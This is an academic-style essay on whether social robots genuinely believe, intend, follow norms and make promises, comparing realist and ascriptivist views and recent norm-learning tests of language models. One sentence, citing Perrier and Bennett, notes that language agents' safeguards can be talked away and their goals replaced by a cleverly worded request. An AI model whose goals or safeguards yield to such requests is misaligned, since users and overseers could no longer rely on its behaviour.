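# Are Robots Social Agents? Realist and Ascriptivist Accounts of Robot Capacities

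## What does it mean to say that a robot's capacities are real, or that they are ascribed?

Engineers build social robots to interact with people in roughly the ways people interact with each other. These robots greet visitors, take turns in conversation, hand things over and give way in corridors. The people who make and study them describe them in words for human action. In *Robophilosophy*, a glossary entry on the philosophical study of such machines, Seibt lists "recognize", "collaborate", "smile" and "greet" among these verbs and calls the usage metaphorical. Whether it is only metaphorical is disputed. Realists hold that a robot recognises, intends or promises only if it has certain properties of its own, whatever anyone thinks of it. Ascriptivists hold that at least some of these capacities consist, wholly or partly, in what observers or communities ascribe to the robot.

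A hospital delivery robot is carrying samples down a wide corridor where two doctors stand talking. There is plenty of room between them, but the robot leaves its straight line and goes round them. At the nurses' station it unloads and tells a nurse, "I will be back at three." The detour comes from *What does it take to be a social agent?* (Fernández Castro, Hakli and Clodic, 2020). In that paper's example, a robot is crossing a room towards the exit, and the hypothesis offered is that it was aware of a norm against walking between people in conversation. Did the hospital robot respect that norm, and did it make the nurse a promise?

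Knowing how the robot is engineered does not settle either question. In *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*, Hakli and Seibt describe one way to program such a detour, which Felix Lindner and Carola Eschenbach worked out. The software marks off the regions of space that people need for what they are doing, and the planner looks for a path that gets in their way as little as possible. No step represents what anybody thinks. The robot could produce the sentence about three o'clock from a timetable and a template. Two readers who agree on every fact about the machine can still disagree about whether it respects norms. One will conclude that it does not, because it is only doing geometry. The other will answer that respecting the norm amounts to keeping out of a space because other people are using it, and that we call a human porter considerate without examining his brain.

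### The terms

A capacity is something a system can do or undergo. Mental capacities are capacities for states such as belief, desire, intention or feeling. Normative capacities are capacities to understand and follow norms, make commitments and answer for what one does. The detour and the announcement mainly raise questions about normative capacities, but they also raise questions about mental ones, because a system probably can't be considerate of two people talking if it has no idea that they are talking.

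A social agent is an agent that can take part in social interaction as more than an object or a tool. Accounts differ on how much this requires. Fernández Castro and colleagues require behaviour that makes sense as the product of beliefs, desires and intentions, sensitivity to the presence of other agents, and some tendency to seek them out. They add two normative requirements. A social agent must understand its own and others' behaviour in the light of social expectations and adjust to them, and it must respond when others break a norm, for instance by blaming them or asking for reasons. They do not require consciousness or speech. The hospital robot does well on sensitivity to others but badly on responding to broken norms, since it does not react if a visitor in a hurry walks straight between the two doctors. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams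 instead define a social agent as any agent capable of social action at some level of abstraction. They take agency to require interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and they define social action in terms of "face", the term in politeness theory for a person's public self-image.

Realism is a view about what it would take for a robot to have a capacity, and it does not imply that any robot has one. Mark Bickhard, whose chapter Hakli and Seibt summarise, denies that present robots are genuine social agents but allows that machines with a different architecture might be. Both claims are realist. Ascriptivism does not always credit robots with capacities either. If everyone on the ward treats the robot as a trolley with a voice, an ascriptivist may have to agree that it has promised nothing.

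### Three things "ascribed" can mean

"Ascribed" often means only attributed, in the sense that a person describes or treats something as having a capacity. When the nurse watches the detour and says that the robot did not want to disturb the doctors, she attributes a desire to it, which is a psychological fact about her. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, complain that researchers keep confusing this kind of fact with others. They separate four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think that robots have minds, what kinds of mental states people ascribe to robots, and whether ascribing them helps people to predict what a robot will do. In their example, viewers say that Donald Duck chases the chipmunks because he is angry about the stolen popcorn, though they know that there is no anger.

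Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, doubts that people can attribute a state to a robot while leaving open whether the state is real. He argues that to attribute a belief to a robot is to believe that the robot has it, so somebody who only uses the words has not attributed anything. Thellman and Ziemke later joined him in a survey that builds on this definition, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*. The disagreement matters a good deal for how one reads a questionnaire, but it has no bearing on whether the robot has the state. A nurse who calls a robot considerate can be right or wrong, whether speaking sincerely or loosely. So a realist can accept any amount of attribution, on either definition, without concluding that robots have the states attributed to them.

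A much stronger claim is that having a capacity consists in being interpretable in a certain way. Interpretivists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that are best interpreted by ascribing them. This view draws heavily on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Nobody has to be doing the interpreting. A robot making its rounds through an empty wing at night is as interpretable as it was at noon. People can also attribute capacities to a robot that the best interpretation would not support. If a technician is steering the robot by remote control, a nurse who does not know this may admire the robot's tact, but on the best interpretation the tact is the technician's.

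Interpretivism is easy to confuse with two more cautious views. An instrumentalist holds that ascribing beliefs to a robot is justified by its usefulness, and makes no claim about what is inside the robot. A fictionalist holds that such talk is part of a pretence and is not literally true. Mölder, in *Mind Re-ascribed*, defends an ascription theory of mind and insists that it is a version of interpretivism and neither of the others. Only the interpretivist would say that a robot that passes every test of interpretation literally has beliefs. Interpretivism also raises some difficulty for Thellman and Ziemke's four questions. They treat the existence of robot minds as independent of whether mental vocabulary predicts robot behaviour well, which is sensible for designing experiments, but an interpretivist takes that predictive success to be a large part of what having a mind is. Thellman and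 Ziemke recognise the difficulty, and note that one can accept Dennett's account of how people predict behaviour while rejecting his account of what mental states are.

Finally, communities confer statuses. A slip of paper is proof of payment because people take it to be one, and examining the ink would not reveal that status. In her chapter of the Hakli and Seibt collection, Seibt uses a simplified formula from John Searle, a philosopher of social institutions: a thing of kind Z is part of social reality if and only if there are some X, Y and C such that X takes Y to count as a Z in circumstances C. In the robot's case, X could be the ward staff, Y the robot's sentence, Z a commitment to return, and C an ordinary shift on which the staff plan their work around such announcements and hold someone to them. If the ward works this way, a nurse who finds no robot at three has a grievance, though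 whether it is against the robot or the hospital is a separate question. Otherwise, the robot's sentence was only a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The name "ascriptivism" goes back to discussion of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose narrower claim concerned statements about actions.

Conferral depends less than interpretation on what the thing itself is like. An interpretation has to fit the behaviour and can be displaced by a better one, whereas a status can attach to a poor candidate. A treasurer who cannot add is still the treasurer until the club removes her. But interpretivism and the theory of conferred status are both ascriptivist in the sense that they are accounts of what it is to have a capacity. The nurse's remark about the detour is an observation rather than such an account, and a realist, an interpretivist and a believer in conferred statuses can all explain why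 she made it.

### Why social robotics raised the question

The question became pressing when engineers began to build machines designed to prompt such ascriptions. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cynthia Breazeal and her colleagues made Kismet, a robotic head with movable eyes, ears and lips. According to a 2003 review in American Scientist of her book *Designing Sociable Robots* (2002), Kismet could track faces and toys and pick up the emotional tone of speech, and it made a sad face when nobody paid attention to it, which usually led people to try to engage it. In the book, Breazeal describes the aim as a robot with which people interact "as if it were a person, and ultimately as a friend". She writes that people should ideally treat Kismet as if it had thoughts, desires and feelings, and adds, "Believability is the goal. Realism is not necessary." She is probably using "realism"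 as animators do, to mean closeness to a living model, but the remark could equally be used to set aside the philosophical question of whether the robot's capacities are real.

Breazeal's team did not always set the question aside in the same way. *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, by Breazeal and Scassellati, says that for social interaction the human must believe that the robot has beliefs, desires and intentions. This asks for more than as-if treatment, since people can act as if a robot had these states without believing that it does. *Schmoozing with Robots*, an essay from the Kismet project, cites research in which people were polite to computers and took care not to hurt their feelings, but insisted afterwards that they had treated the computer as a machine.

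The same essay explains the purpose of the as-if treatment by comparing it to how parents treat a newborn. They act as though the baby already had wishes and intentions that it was trying to communicate. They respond consistently to its noises and grimaces, and through those responses the child gradually learns what its acts mean to others. The designers hoped that a robot might pick up social skills in a similar way. A realist can accept this account, in which ascription helps to cause a capacity that the child then has in its own right. An ascriptivist makes a different claim, that the ascription is part of what the capacity is. Even this causal process was incomplete in Kismet, which, as the *American Scientist* reviewer pointed out, had no algorithms for social learning and could neither learn to tell people apart nor remember earlier encounters.

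The whole programme was awkward for philosophers because of an old assumption that social interaction is reciprocal. According to Hakli and Seibt, traditional conceptions of social interaction presuppose consciousness, rationality, intentionality, free will and normative agency in all the partners. Roboticists had their own version of the assumption. *Schmoozing with Robots* calls it critical, in human social exchange, that each participant view the other as being "like me". On the ward, the robot says when it will be back, and the nurse thanks it and plans her afternoon accordingly. On the assumption of reciprocity, this is a social interaction only if the robot has capacities to match hers, however complete her half of it was.

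Yet people do seem to accept robots as partners. Seibt argues that these reactions, if sincere, are evidence against limiting sociality to beings with the full human set of capacities, and she proposes treating sociality as a matter of degree. A realist will reply that sincere people can be wrong about what they are dealing with, and that their behaviour shows only what they attribute to it. The inference is incomplete as it stands, because people's reactions are evidence about what sociality is only if being a social partner depends partly on being taken for one. That premise is at least partly ascriptivist and needs a separate argument.

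### Other names for the contrast, and mixed views

Writers draw this contrast in different ways. Fernández Castro and colleagues ask whether robots can "really" be social agents or whether this is just a useful way of talking, and they choose the second view. Their contrast between realism and instrumentalism is close to the one between realism and ascriptivism but not identical, because someone who finds the talk useful may still think that genuine sociality depends on what is inside the agent. Fernández Castro and colleagues expressly allow that there may be much more to sociality than interpretation reveals. Other writers contrast properties with relations. On the relational view, an entity's moral standing arises from how people encounter and relate to it, and not from its properties alone. In her chapter for the Hakli and Seibt collection, Seibt objects that a relational approach which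 looks only at how people subjectively regard a robot gives up the classifications that a public ethical debate needs.

The newest use of "realist" is also the most confusing. Datteri calls an ordinary person's beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real a "folk-ontological stance", and he sorts these stances into realist and non-realist ones. Thellman and colleagues do the same in their survey, where they classed participants as anti-realists if they chose the statement that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions. A realist in the survey's sense thinks that robots have minds. A realist in the philosophical debate thinks that whether robots have minds depends on the robots, and could therefore choose the same statement as the survey's anti-realists.

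One can be a realist about mental capacities and an ascriptivist about normative ones. Whether the hospital robot believes that the samples are urgent would then depend on what goes on inside it, while whether it has a commitment to return at three would depend on what the ward treats as binding. Companies are already treated in a similar way. A company can owe money and break contracts because the law gives it that standing, though few people suppose that it feels embarrassed. This combined view is harder to defend if making a promise requires an intention to bind oneself, as many would say of promises between people. Realism about intention would then also apply to promising, and the ascriptivist would have to argue that a community can confer a commitment without such an intention.

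One can also hold the reverse combination, that a robot has beliefs if its behaviour can be interpreted in terms of them, but can make promises only if it really grasps what an obligation is. The philosopher Laitinen at least makes the same division. He accepts that people need the intentional stance in dealing with robots, but calls a fully "personifying" stance towards them a category mistake. He also finds the choice between full persons and mere things too coarse to describe social robots.

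## What would a robot need in order really to believe, want and intend?

A realist who claims that the hospital robot intends to be back at three, or that it intends nothing, has to say what in the robot would make the claim true. For people, philosophers of action usually answer with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory. It takes an agent to be a being that can act intentionally, and it explains intentional action by the mental states and events that cause it. On that theory, the robot went round the doctors intentionally only if something in it amounted to a belief and a desire and caused the detour. The most permissive realists accept any internal states that function as beliefs and desires do. Stricter ones also require that the system have something to lose, or that it be conscious.

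### States that do the right job

Christian List and Philip Pettit, who study whether groups such as companies can be agents, give a deliberately basic account of agency. Laukyte (2017) applies it to machines in *Artificial agents among us*. On this account, an agent needs states that represent how its environment is, states that motivate it by specifying how the environment should be, and the capacity to process both and act to make the environment match. It must also do this reasonably well, so its states have to fit its environment, its actions and each other. Laukyte imagines a thermostat that registers 15 °C, has a target of 25 °C and sets the temperature to 10 °C. If it did this while in working order, it would not be a rational agent.

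List and Pettit's example is a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. As Pettit describes it, the robot must somehow register the details of each scene because the bottles vary in size, shape, distance and direction. A factory arm that always swings through the same arc will also right bottles if they arrive in the right place, but nothing in the arm represents where a bottle is.

The hospital robot could satisfy the account as follows. A laser scanner measures the distance to everything around the robot, and software turns the measurements into a map that shows the two doctors as obstacles surrounded by a region to avoid. The robot's memory stores the destination and the time separately. The planner searches the map for routes, scores each for length and intrusion, and picks the one with the lowest score. The controller turns that route into wheel speeds, compares the robot's actual position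 with the planned one many times a second, and corrects the difference. If a porter parks a bed across the corridor, the scanner detects it, the map changes and the planner finds another route. The map functions as a belief and the stored destination as a desire. The chosen route functions roughly as an intention, since the robot keeps to it until new information makes another route better.

Many present robots are agents in this sense, though List and Pettit think agency can involve more. Laukyte notes that they contrast a "bare-bones" robot with the full agency of groups. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) objects that agency requires scrutiny of one's own ends and desires. The hospital robot lacks this capacity, since it never considers whether three o'clock is a sensible time to come back. List and Pettit do add capacities for practical reasoning and critical reflection,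 but the paper objects that they don't explain how these connect to their functional model.

It is also unclear whether the basic account is realist. Laukyte reads it through Dennett's intentional stance, which doesn't require us to look at a machine's inner workings or suppose that a thermostat wants anything. Read that way, the account belongs with interpretivism or instrumentalism. It is realist only if it holds that the representing and motivating states exist as working parts of the machine. A second robot, for example, might follow a magnetic strip in the floor that engineers have bent around the spot where doctors usually stand. On most days it would behave like the first robot, but only the first contains anything that represents the doctors.

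In *Representation and Agency* (April 2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that this choice affects what an agent needs. He contrasts realist accounts with "instrumentalist" ones, by which he means any view on which representing is a matter of showing a certain pattern of behaviour. If we attribute goals to a system because of such a pattern, its behaviour has to be coherent. If goals are real internal items, a system can have them and still behave incoherently. Suppose the robot stores two goals, delivering samples and keeping its battery charged, and gives priority to whichever it checked last. It turns back and forth between the charger and the ward until it runs flat in the corridor, even though it really has both goals. Shea concludes that realists should add a condition that an agent must have mechanisms that trade its goals off against each other in a fairly stable way, and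 that it needs them more as its machinery for pursuing goals becomes more complex. Since people are often incoherent too, he treats this as a matter of degree. List and Pettit already require an agent's attitudes to fit one another, but Shea explains why a realist can't assume that they will.

### Learning systems and language models

Engineers wrote the hospital robot's planner by hand, and some philosophers think that a system can have goals of its own only if it learns. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares two methods of training. A supervised learner adjusts its outputs to match answers its trainers supply. A reinforcement learner tries different outputs, receives numerical rewards, and learns which outputs lead to more reward later. Both learn to respond selectively to inputs, so both meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. Butlin argues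 that only the reinforcement learner is an agent, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that some of these systems use a model of their environment to search forward through the consequences of possible actions, and that we may reasonably say they act for reasons.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks that acting for reasons takes more than forward search. He describes agency along five dimensions. Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek out certain states and maintain them despite disturbance, autonomy is functioning without outside intervention, and efficacy is affecting the world directly. Planning is pursuing goals over a long period, and intentionality, as he uses the word, is acting for reasons. He argues that forward search shows only an advanced sort of goal-directedness.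 A system that uses it works out what each action would lead to and how valuable that outcome is, whereas a system that acts from habit just stores a value for each action.

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to tell goal-directed control from habit in animals. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive and watch whether the animal presses less straight away or carries on out of habit. One could test the hospital robot in a similar way by informing it that the nurses' station no longer needs samples. A robot with goal-directed control would drop the trip as soon as it registered the change, while one with only habits would keep driving to the station until enough unrewarded trips had lowered the value of going there. The test is useful to a realist because it uses behaviour to find out about a mechanism.

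Dung holds that intentionality requires beliefs, and he takes the conditions for belief from Newen and Starzak. A system's information must be separate enough from its motives that the same information can combine with different motives. The information must have some structure, typically with elements that stand for objects and properties. The system must also be able to sort new information and revise what it has stored. The hospital robot goes some way towards meeting these conditions. It uses its record that a door is closed on both delivery and charging trips, and it deletes the record when its scanner finds the door open. Dung adds the ability to reflect on one's reasons as reasons and to endorse or reject them, which the robot plainly lacks. He proposes that beliefs and this ability are together sufficient for intentional agency, but leaves open whether the combination is necessary.

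He is stricter about the robot's planning. Following Butlin, he credits a system with a grasp of means and ends only if it has learned at least some of it, because hard-wired routines are inflexible. This seems to conflict with his own requirement that an account of agency should not depend on whether an agent evolved or was built. A hand-written planner that finds new routes on a map it builds itself seems to have the flexibility he wants.

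Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to classify. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls those who ascribe any mentality to them inflationists and their opponents deflationists, but observes that most writers argue only about some particular capacity. Dung says we can best predict a sufficiently complex model by attributing to it the goal of accurate text prediction. But he thinks ChatGPT lacks autonomy, because it does nothing until somebody prompts it, and that a model that only produces text lacks efficacy on its own, because it needs a human to act on the text.

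That verdict is explicitly about models without additions, but engineers do add to them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, describe "language agents", programs that repeatedly call a language model for different cognitive tasks and store their goals as readable sentences. If the hospital robot worked this way, an inspector could open a file and find the line "take the samples to the nurses' station by three". Evidence about an internal state is rarely more direct. But a sentence in a file is a goal only if it steers the robot. To check that, the inspector would have to change the sentence and see whether the robot goes somewhere else.

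Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, deny that language agents are normal agents. They argue that these agents inherit the faults of the models inside them, which make things up, behave in ways that are hard to predict, and have safeguards that people can talk them out of. If a cleverly worded request can replace a system's goals, the system falls short of the coherence that Shea requires. How far this applies to later systems has to be tested case by case.

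Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject much of this scepticism. They think many sceptics commit one of two fallacies. The first is to infer from "it does text prediction" that "it is just text prediction", which is no better than inferring from the fibres in a banknote that it has no value. The second is to treat poor performance as evidence that a capacity is absent. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody infers that they have no minds. Cappelen and Dever's own argument starts from a plain observation, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask it for the capital of France. They then rely on connections between mental capacities, so that a system which understands and answers must also have beliefs, goals and other such capacities. Setting consciousness aside, they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

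Both fallacies are real, but a careful sceptic can avoid them. A single wrong answer shows little. An answer that changes whenever someone rephrases the question is better evidence, because it suggests that no stable state lies behind the answers. A realist may also object that "it understands the question" is an attribution, and that we wanted to find out whether it is true. Cappelen and Dever defend such observations at length as a legitimate starting point, and devote a section to arguing that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, can't help us discover a model's mental states. Dung, by contrast, lists methods for tracking internal representations as evidence, along with behaviour and knowledge of the training and the algorithm. He says we can know that the Go program AlphaGo can plan to some extent just from knowing that it simulates future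 play. A realist about working parts has to agree with Dung that evidence about internal workings counts.

### A stake in the world

Nothing described so far requires that anything matter to the robot. If it fails to deliver the samples, a patient may suffer and the hospital may complain, but the robot is no worse off. Mark Bickhard, the philosopher who denies that present robots are genuinely social, thinks a stake in the outcome is what they are missing.

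Bickhard's argument begins with physics. A system is at thermodynamic equilibrium when nothing drives any further change in it. Singularity Weblog's *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, a report of an interview, gives his example of a rock, which can sit in isolation at equilibrium for billions of years. A living cell is far from equilibrium and dies if isolated, because it exists only while energy and matter keep flowing through it. Some systems of this sort help to keep themselves going, and Bickhard calls them self-maintaining. A candle flame, for example, melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air. A bacterium also changes what it does to suit its circumstances, swimming on while the sugar around it gets richer and turning otherwise. Bickhard calls systems like this recursively self-maintaining.

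According to Hakli and Seibt, Bickhard derives a natural kind of success and failure from this. A process functions well or badly depending on whether it helps to maintain the system, whatever anyone thinks of it. A process can also presuppose another process, or presuppose that conditions are right, and Bickhard bases his account of representation on this. When the bacterium swims on, it presupposes that what lies ahead will feed it. If the sweet substance turns out to be useless to it, the bacterium has made a mistake by its own standard, whereas a wrong entry on the hospital robot's map is a mistake only by the standards of the people who want the samples delivered. So Bickhard's condition bears on believing and wanting as well as on being social. The condition does not require consciousness, and a bacterium comes closer to meeting it than any robot on the ward.

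Such agents become social when they have to coordinate with each other. They form what Bickhard calls situation conventions, shared ways of understanding the situation that can arise without prior reasoning, as when two people who meet in a corridor each step to the right. Hakli and Seibt report his view that agents set up and repair these conventions because they have interests at stake. A robot can't have a stake in existing as a social agent if it has no stake in existing.

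A robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low looks after itself in a sense, but if it fails to get there, it merely stops. A technician can recharge it a month later and send it on its rounds, which nobody can do for a starved bacterium. Bickhard complains in the interview that every part of a robot is like a rock. He allows, however, that a robot that has to learn its way about might begin to have a stake, by maintaining what it has learned and what it has become through learning. This concession weakens the tie to thermodynamics, because learned skills can sit inertly on a disk. If a robot could have a stake in keeping them, what matters is how the system is organised, and metabolism is only the familiar way of achieving that organisation. A candle flame is far from equilibrium and wants nothing, so being far from equilibrium is clearly not enough either.

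Bickhard also considers the objection that a good enough simulation of sociality is sociality, just as a computer that simulates running a program does run it. He replies that we can't tell until we know what sociality consists in, since a simulated calculator really adds but a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything. If sociality were only a pattern of moves, a robot that made all the moves would be social. On his account, though, the moves depend on interests, and a system without interests may fall short where relationships develop and accumulate a history. If the robot and the nurse misunderstood each other about three o'clock, the robot would apologise because its script contains an apology, whereas a colleague would try to put things right because he needs her goodwill. Bickhard adds that this difference matters to the ethics of our dealings with robots.

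This answer refutes the general claim that simulating a thing always produces it. It is less effective against someone who imagines a simulation that also repairs misunderstandings, develops over years and remembers old quarrels. Such a simulation would lack only a stake, and the two sides disagree about whether sociality requires one.

### Consciousness and original intentionality

John Searle set a stricter condition, which is that a robot's states must have original intentionality. Intentionality is the "aboutness" of mental states, so a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Searle held that such a belief has this intentionality in its own right. A sentence in a weather report is also about the rain, but only because people use those words to mean it. Its meaning is derived and observer-relative, like the value of a banknote. Sometimes we only speak as if there were intentionality,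 as when someone says that the lawn is thirsty.

On this view, the patterns in the robot's memory stand for a corridor only because engineers and users take them to. Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese Room, imagines a person who knows no Chinese and follows rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The person gives perfect answers without understanding any of them, so Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. Some critics proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and motors. Searle replied that the camera signals would reach the person in the room as more symbols. He also argued that a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. He allowed that a machine might qualify, since he regarded the brain as a machine and accepted that another with the same causal powers might think.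 But on his account, present robots have beliefs only in the derived or the as-if sense.

The robot's map is a hard case for Searle because it does not look observer-relative. A paper map guides no one until someone reads it, but the robot updates its map when a bed blocks the corridor and takes another route, even when no one is watching. Searle could answer that regular correspondence is not meaning, since a tree's rings correspond to its age without being about it. Bickhard agrees that correlation alone can't make something a representation, but he argues that the system's stake in the world supplies what is missing, with no need for consciousness. Cappelen and Dever argue that language models either meet such requirements or do not need to, often by pointing out how varied human capacities are.

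Even a realist who requires consciousness can disagree with Searle about robots. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that an artifact can sustain a conscious, intelligent mind if its input-output architecture is comparable to a human brain's, whatever its internal workings. He concludes that conscious machines are closer than most people realise. Dung prefers to keep consciousness out of the definition of agency because consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate. Including it would make agency just as contestable, and the concept of agency could no longer explain anything on its own. He leaves open whether some forms of agency require experience.

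### Which property is the right one?

The hospital robot is an agent on List and Pettit's basic account, an agent in some respects on Dung's, and no genuine social agent on Bickhard's, while Searle would deny that it has any beliefs of its own. Publishing all of the robot's code would not end the dispute. Recent papers add further criteria. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, look for actions and goals that are constantly influenced by an accessible history, an adaptable repertoire, and the environment. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require action grounded in beliefs and desires, coherence with a model of the world, and causes that an investigator can trace. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy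 of Language Models*, attribute the parallel dispute over language models to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. If they are right, more test results won't settle that dispute. An ascriptivist can fairly object that realists can't say whether the robot is an agent until someone has chosen the property that matters, and that this choice looks like a matter of opinion.

Realists reply that our not knowing what makes something true doesn't mean that nothing does. Fool's gold was not gold even when nobody could say what gold was. *Agency as a functional kind* follows this model and looks for a single "super-explanatory" property that accounts for the other features agents share. One weakness of the comparison is that chemists had agreed samples of gold to examine, whereas the agreed samples of agents are people and some other animals. People, at least, represent their surroundings,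 keep themselves alive and are conscious, so studying them won't show which of these properties is essential. Robots can have some of these properties without the others, but we don't agree on which robots are agents, so we can't use them to check a theory.

The realist can also ask separately whether a robot represents outcomes, whether it has a stake in anything and whether it is conscious. The answer to each question depends on the robot. Realists agree on a good deal here, for instance that a remotely steered robot has no tact of its own. Dung sets aside the research on what people attribute to machines, because superficial features such as physical appearance drive those attributions. He leaves open whether his five dimensions capture the nature of agency or are only a useful way to divide it up. If usefulness decides, human interests help to fix what the word "agent" means. This gives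 the ascriptivist only limited support, because those interests do not determine whether a particular robot fits that meaning. Similarly, a hospital can require any robot over a metre and a half tall to use the goods lift, but the rule does not change a robot's height.

This reply answers the charge that realism has no subject matter, but it leaves realism without a simple verdict. A nurse who wants to know whether the robot really intended to be back at three can find out what it had stored and whether it would have dropped the trip if the ward had cancelled the delivery. Realists have not agreed on how much more a robot needs in order to intend something.

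## What would a robot need in order really to follow norms and make commitments?

A robot could intend to be back at three without owing it to anyone, just as a porter can plan his afternoon without promising anything. The hospital robot would need normative capacities to owe it to the nurse to return, and realists disagree about these capacities as much as they do about intentions.

Most accounts begin with the difference between doing what a norm requires and following the norm. A patient who has lost his voice keeps the ward's rule of silence at night, but he doesn't follow it, because he would be just as quiet without the rule. An agent follows a norm only if it behaves as it does at least partly because of the norm. The robot's detour round the two doctors is a harder case, because the norm against walking between people in conversation helps to explain it. The engineers had that norm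 in mind when they wrote the planner. But engineers also design speed limiters to keep lorries within the law, and we don't usually think that a limiter obeys the law.

### Three stages

In *The problem of understanding social norms*, Brandl and Esken (2017) hold that whether robots are social agents depends on whether they understand norms. According to Hakli and Seibt's summary, the chapter describes three stages of social behaviour. At the lowest stage, agents conform for instrumental reasons to regularities that the dominant members of their group enforce, as chimpanzees do, for example, in how they treat infants. At the next stage, agents follow a rule because others expect it of them. Brandl and Esken think three-year-olds reach this stage, since they protest when somebody breaks a norm. At the highest stage, agents follow a rule with the understanding that it applies to every case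 of its kind, and its force comes from the rule itself.

Suppose a ward forbids phones in the medicine room. A nurse who cares only about enforcement takes her phone in whenever the manager is away. A nurse who cares about what her colleagues expect leaves it outside until she learns they no longer mind. A nurse who understands the rule as a rule thinks her colleagues are now breaking it.

The hospital robot arguably hasn't reached even the lowest stage. It would go on making its detours if the staff stopped caring about them, and it wouldn't learn a new one if they shouted at it. If it learned to keep away from the drugs trolley because nurses pressed its stop button whenever it passed too close, that would be evidence that it responds to enforcement. But to show that it follows a rule because people expect it to, the robot would have to respond to expectations that nobody has enforced.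 For instance, it might wait outside a bay where a family seems to want privacy, and object when another robot enters.

Evidence for the highest stage would have to come from cases the engineers never considered. For example, two people signing across a corridor are in conversation, and so is a patient talking to her daughter on a wall screen. A robot that grasped the norm would keep out of the way in both cases. It would also see that a resuscitation team doesn't need to go round anyone. If the engineers had added sign language and wall screens to the list of regions to avoid, the same behaviour would be much weaker evidence, because they, rather than the robot, would have extended the norm to these cases.

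Brandl and Esken deny full social agency to robots below the highest stage, because they think only that stage involves a genuine understanding of norms. In their abstract, they consider an argument that a basic sensitivity to norms does not require mindreading, the ability to represent what others think, and might therefore exist in other animals. They reject this argument using Searle's theory of institutional facts, which covers conferred statuses such as being proof of payment, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory of collective intentionality, the capacity to think and act as a "we". If norms belong to a group in this way, an animal that has learned which behaviour gets it bitten has not thereby learned a norm. Brandl and Esken likewise argue that robots' social behaviour does not reach the level at which understanding norms becomes crucial.

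If protesting at a broken norm shows only that a child follows rules because others expect it, then by this standard three-year-olds are not yet social agents in the full sense. Brandl and Esken can accept that, since they say they are discussing a strong sense of the term. But a three-year-old is plainly a participant in family life, not an object or a tool, and many adults follow a dress code only because others expect it. The highest stage therefore seems to be a good test of whether someone understands a norm, but it is doubtful as a minimum requirement for taking part in social interaction. Fernández Castro and colleagues instead ask for sensitivity to expectations and some response to broken norms, which is close to what the three-year-old already has.

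### Recent tests

Brandl and Esken wrote that there was no evidence in sight that robots understand norms. Language models have since made such evidence much easier to look for, because researchers can ask a model about any situation they can describe. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predict norms more accurately than individual people do. This ability matters for Brandl and Esken's middle stage, since acting on expectations requires knowing what they are. But it doesn't show that a model follows the norms it predicts, just as an anthropologist's ability to predict what a village will find rude doesn't show that she is polite there.

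Prior knowledge is also a problem. Language models learn from what people have written, which includes a great deal about manners, so a correct answer may only repeat a familiar one. *Reading the Room* (2026) addresses this with 48 "silly norms", arbitrary rules that are unlikely to appear as norms in a model's training data. Some come from an existing set of instructions for language models, such as to write more than 400 words. The experimenters don't state the rule, so the model has to infer it from how a community of other participants behaves. The instruction itself is ordinary, but the model has to learn that this community demands it. The paper defends using arbitrary rules on the grounds that human societies also enforce arbitrary dress codes and greeting rituals.

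Hadfield and Shu (2026), in *NormGym*, also use hidden, arbitrary norms, but make the model a newcomer with its own task. It has to learn which actions the community permits from how others behave and the sanctions they receive, then apply the norm in new situations. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but struggled to learn from what other agents did and what happened to them. Hadfield and Shu found that further training may not be enough to fix this.

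Changing course after a sanction is roughly what Brandl and Esken describe at their lowest stage. The difficulty in learning from other agents' sanctions is more revealing, because a norm applies to others as well as to oneself. A model that treats a sanction only as a consequence of its own last move has not learned this. Even a model that learned perfectly from other agents' punishments might only be trying to avoid being punished itself. To test whether it responds to expectations or only to enforcement, an experimenter would have to remove the sanctions, make this clear to the model, and see whether it still did what the others expected.

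Arbitrary norms also have a drawback as a test of the highest stage. A rule about writing more than 400 words has no evident purpose in these experiments, so a model can't use its purpose to decide an unusual case. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that machine ethics has neglected the spirit of norms, which rigid interpretation often misses. A robot that knows why people shouldn't walk between two speakers can work out what to do about the wall screen. Experimenters could give the model a purpose to understand by testing a familiar norm, but the model may have already read about that norm, whereas an invented one would be new to it.

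One way round this is to keep the norm familiar and vary the scene. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) does this with 1,000 questions for each of nine norms or conflicts between norms, using settings such as gardens, kitchens and living rooms. Having so many questions for each norm lets the researchers compare the effects of particular norms. A model that handled a norm correctly in the kitchen but not in the garden would probably not have grasped that the norm applies to every case of its kind.

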